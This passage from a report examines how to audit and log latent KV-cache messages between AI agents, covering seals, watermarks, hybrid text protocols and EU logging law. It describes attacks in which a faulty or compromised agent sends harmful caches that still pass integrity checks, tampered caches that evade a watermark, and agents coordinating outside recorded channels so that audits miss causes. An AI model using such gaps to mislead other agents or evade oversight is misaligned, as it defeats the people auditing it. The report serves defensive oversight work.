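Rebuilding a cache from its inputs saves the most space, but the result may not be identical to the original. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Running a model on a different processor, or with a different number of requests at once, can change the order in which it adds numbers.

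These differences are usually too small to affect the receiver, but even one changed bit gives a different digest. An auditor whose rebuilt cache fails the check can't tell from the digest whether the cause is rounding or tampering. Saving a few thousand of the original numbers would let the auditor check whether the rebuilt cache is close to the original, but it wouldn't rule out a targeted change elsewhere in the cache.

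Rebuilding also requires the original model, which METR lacked for most of the Hugging Face agents. Qwen3-4B's weights take up about 8 gigabytes, roughly as much as the caches for 30 problems, so an operator of small models has little reason to delete them.

### Sealing a message with a manifest

Brito and Baquero built an integrity manifest to detect changes to a cache between the sender and the receiver. It depends on a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The procedure goes like this:

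1. When a specialist finishes, the software computes the SHA-256 digest of its cache.
2. It writes a manifest that lists the specialist, the problem and session, the model, the shape and format of the cache, the digest of the cache, and a digest of the specialist's written statement. The items always appear in the same order and format.
3. It computes the tag $t = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{manifest})$, where $K$ is the secret key.
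4. The cache, the manifest and the tag go to the coordinator.
5. Before the coordinator reads the cache, the software recomputes the digest and the tag. If either doesn't match, it rejects the cache.

Including the session prevents an attacker from reusing a genuine cache from another run, and including the digest of the written statement prevents anyone from pairing a genuine cache with a different statement.

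In a test on recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones. This evidence is limited because the old runs hadn't kept the caches, so the test compared only their recorded identities and descriptions, not the numbers in them. Separate tests used real tensors (blocks of numbers like those in a cache). The software rejected a tensor after the researchers changed one value, multiplied values by eight or reversed their signs, and it also rejected the wrong session and the wrong key. These results were expected because SHA-256 is reliable. The practical risks are in the software around it, such as a stolen key or a part of the system that skips the check.

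The operator also must decide what to do after a rejection. Brito and Baquero compared leaving out the rejected specialist with using its written statement instead. On HiddenBench, accuracy was 0.338 when the specialist was left out and 0.185 when its statement was used. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the scores were 0.450 and 0.460 respectively, so neither option is always better.

#### A seal doesn't show that a message is harmless

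A valid manifest shows that the cache hasn't changed since someone with the key sealed it. If the specialist is faulty or under an attacker's control and produces a harmful cache, the software will still seal it.

Brito and Baquero measured how much damage one such specialist can do. When they replaced its latent steps with random numbers and left its prompt entries alone, the whole team's accuracy fell from 0.323 to zero. When they instead instructed a specialist to argue for a particular wrong answer, the coordinator gave that answer on 27 of 65 problems. In both cases, the cache would pass the manifest check if the change came before the seal.

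The manifest would still help an investigator by linking the harmful cache to the specialist that sent it. If the manifest uses a message authentication code, the sender and the checker share one key, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. With a digital signature, only the sender has the signing key, but anyone can check the signature. Outside auditors would therefore have good reason to ask for signatures.

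### Marking the numbers themselves

*KVMARK* proposes hiding a secret pattern in the cache instead of attaching a seal to it. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 coordinates in every head. The software then adds or subtracts a small amount $\alpha$ at each position:

$$\tilde{V}_{s,j} = V_{s,j} + \alpha\,\sigma_{s,j}$$

Here $V_{s,j}$ is the original value at position $s$ and coordinate $j$, and the key determines whether $\sigma_{s,j}$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The keys in the cache get a similar pattern.

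To find the pattern, the software multiplies each number by its sign and takes the average. The signs look random to anyone without the key. Suppose four values are 4, 4, −1 and −1, the signs are +, −, + and −, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The marked values are 4.5, 3.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying by the signs gives 4.5, −3.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which average 0.5. The original values cancel out, leaving $\alpha$. In a real cache they cancel only approximately, so the method relies on averaging over many positions and heads.

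The method detects its own marks well. In 1,500 messages between LatentMAS agents, the score was at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The marks had no clear effect on accuracy on four benchmarks.

However, the published results don't show that the method detects tampering. The software accepts any cache with a score above 0.01, and every attacked cache in the table would pass.

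| Change to the cache | Average score | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Conversion to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| Targeted shift of keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |

*KVMARK* reports 100 per cent detection under all these attacks, but "detection" means the software still found the mark. A watermark meant to break when someone tampers with the cache should instead disappear or trigger a rejection. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the targeted attack, which ruined the system's answers, scored higher than the harmless 8-bit conversion.

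The researchers could also identify which layers an attacker had changed, by comparing the scores of 500 caches before and after the attack. An operator who still had the originals would only need to compare the digests.

The marks are more useful for checking whether an agent used its input. Each agent in a LatentMAS chain adds to the cache it receives, so the planner's mark should still be there at the end. It was there in all 500 normal runs, but in only three of 500 runs in which the critic discarded its input and started again. A separate digest for each agent's block of positions should also reveal whether an agent discarded its input. Neither method detects an agent that keeps its input, adds a valid mark and passes on bad advice.

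The marks also depend on exact positions, so a system that drops old entries to save memory would set off false alarms. Marking is also slow. A cache of only 14 positions took about 224 milliseconds, and the time grows with length. If it grows proportionally, 1,000 positions would take 16 seconds, although better code could reduce this substantially, according to *KVMARK*.

### Sending a short text beside the latent message

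Seals and marks do not make a latent message readable. A hybrid protocol sends a short text with each latent message so that auditors have something to read. In HyLaT, this text is a short answer that gives the conclusion, while the six latent vectors are supposed to hold the explanation.

Mou and colleagues train the model on examples that include a written explanation and an answer. The model processes each example twice, once with the full explanation and once with six vectors in its place. Training reduces the difference between the two runs' hidden states at the token just before the answer. In a second stage, the agents learn to use one another's vectors by practising in conversations.

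With three agents debating over two rounds, HyLaT averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy over eight sets of questions and generated 72 tokens per question. Agents trained on the same data to communicate entirely in text scored 58.4 per cent but needed 505 tokens. Much of the saving comes from leaving the explanations out of the text. A log of a HyLaT debate therefore shows each agent's answer in each round, including any changes, but not the reasons for them.

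#### Checking that the text and the vectors agree

Liu writes that the text and latent parts of a hybrid message must be "cryptographically and semantically bound". A manifest provides the cryptographic binding because it proves that both parts left the sender together, but it doesn't prove that they mean the same thing. HyLaT's training encourages the two parts to agree, but only at one position, and different explanations can lead to the same hidden state just before an answer.

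Reading the text alone is a poor way to find bad latent messages. Brito and Baquero had a verifier score the specialists' written statements and reject the suspicious ones. When one specialist in each team argued for a wrong answer, the verifier did little better than chance, rejecting 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%).

An operator can test whether the receiver follows the text or the vectors by combining the text from a run based on a record that authorises a payment with the vectors from a run based on a record that forbids it. If the receiver still approves nearly every payment, the text is driving its decisions and the log is a good guide to them. If it nearly always refuses, the vectors override the text. In Cheng and colleagues' code-word task, correct facts in the text overrode a mismatched cache, but that task was a simple lookup, and the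 result may not hold for advice or plans.

This test measures how the receiver tends to behave over many runs. It can't show whether the text and vectors agreed in a particular message. Checking that would require a reliable decoder.

Designers can avoid the problem by computing the latent message entirely from logged text. Draft-KV allows this because it converts the cache entries of a written draft. An auditor with the prompt, the draft and the models can repeat the conversion and check that the result matches the stored message, apart from rounding differences. The sender still has to write the draft, so the method loses some of the speed that made latent messages attractive.

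### When agents coordinate through shared work

Some agents coordinate without sending messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly edit one shared document, which in the experiments was a meeting schedule. The software gives each part of the schedule a "pressure" score that rises with problems such as gaps and double bookings. Agents propose changes to the parts with the highest scores, and the software applies the best of the changes that lower the pressure.

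This method solved 48.5 per cent of 270 scheduling problems. Agents that discussed the problems solved 11.1 per cent, and a system with a manager and workers solved 1.5 per cent. All three approaches used very small models. Scheduling also suits the method because fixing one conflict rarely causes another in a distant part of the schedule.

The agents leave no conversation to record, and the finished schedule doesn't show which agent made which change. Rodriguez therefore says that regulated uses need a log of who proposed each change, what the pressure scores were at the time, and whether the change passed the software's check. The log has to include the scores because they rise again over time even if nobody edits the schedule, so an investigator couldn't work them out from the final version.

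The log should also include rejected proposals. In the system with a manager, 180 of the 270 runs made no changes. The manager kept choosing the most difficult part of the schedule, the software kept rejecting the proposals, and nothing else got done. A log of only successful changes would be empty for those runs, so an investigator couldn't tell why they had failed.

These edits are written in words, so a good log would restore nearly everything a transcript provides. Logging would be harder if agents left latent messages in a shared store, a design Liu also describes. Such messages have no fixed receiver, so the log would have to record which agent read each entry and when. Every store that agents can write to needs this kind of log, including ones nobody intended for communication, like the package store in the Hugging Face attack. Otherwise an audit can miss causes, as Du and Chen's *Audita*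 did when agents coordinated outside the recorded channel.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles deal directly with logging:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use.
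- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor how it operates.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

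The Act doesn't mention latent messages, and Article 12 refers to events rather than internal calculations. For one group of systems, which identify people remotely from biometric data, the article lists the minimum contents of a log: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A system could log all of this without saving any hidden states.

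A provider could therefore probably comply without storing complete caches, if its other records were good enough to trace the system's behavior. Storing only caches would probably not be enough. A cache by itself doesn't show when the system rejected an applicant or which agent was involved, and Article 13 requires instructions that explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A cache with a manifest, linked to the action that followed and to a working copy of the model, would make a much stronger case for compliance. This is an interpretation of the text, and regulators have not yet applied these duties to a latent system.

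If a regulator treated complete caches as part of the logs that must be kept for at least six months, the imaginary service would have to hold 51 petabytes of them. Caches computed from job applications may count as personal data, and data protection law limits how long a company can keep such data without a good reason.

Standards could settle some of these questions. Under the Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. ISO and IEC have been drafting an international standard, numbered 24970, on logging for AI systems. In the meantime, many developers use OpenTelemetry. According to Shah and Kathrotia, its conventions for generative AI cover times, roles and tool calls, but not how far each source can be trusted or which cache the model was using. Developers would have to add those fields themselves,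 along with the digest, layers and positions of any latent message.

### Joining records from different organisations

In the cases discussed so far, one operator has controlled every agent and log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what changes when agents from different organisations work together. Each organisation can then control only its own agents, and some failures arise from interactions that no organisation can prevent alone.

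The same limit applies to evidence. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a latent message to a buyer's agent, which then places a mistaken order. The supplier has the prompts that produced the message, and the buyer has the receiving agent and the record of the order, so neither can replay the whole exchange. Articles 19 and 26 wouldn't solve this, because they require each company to keep only the logs under its own control.

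The two sets of records would be easier to join if the companies agreed beforehand to give each message a common identifier and to compute its digest from the same version of the payload. Timestamps may not be enough to match the records, since the companies' clocks may differ by more than the time between two messages. If the buyer's software converts the numbers to another precision before hashing them, the two digests won't match even if nobody has tampered with the message. The supplier should also sign each message with a key that the buyer doesn't have. With a shared key, either company could later produce a false manifest and blame the other.

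The companies may still be unwilling to hand over the payload. Liu warns that internal data can leak private information, and a LatentMAS cache includes entries for the sender's entire prompt. Both companies could store only the digest, and an independent investigator could request the payload after an incident. This works only if the company with the payload keeps it and agrees to release it.

Some of the evidence may belong to a third company. If the buyer rents its model from a provider, only the provider can see which cache the model used, and only the buyer knows which action followed. Shah and Kathrotia point out that neither party can produce the combined record alone. For now, this mostly affects ordinary text agents, because customers generally can't insert latent messages into a rented model. Liu recommends written messages wherever agents must work across organisations or under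 human supervision, since both sides can store and read the same words.
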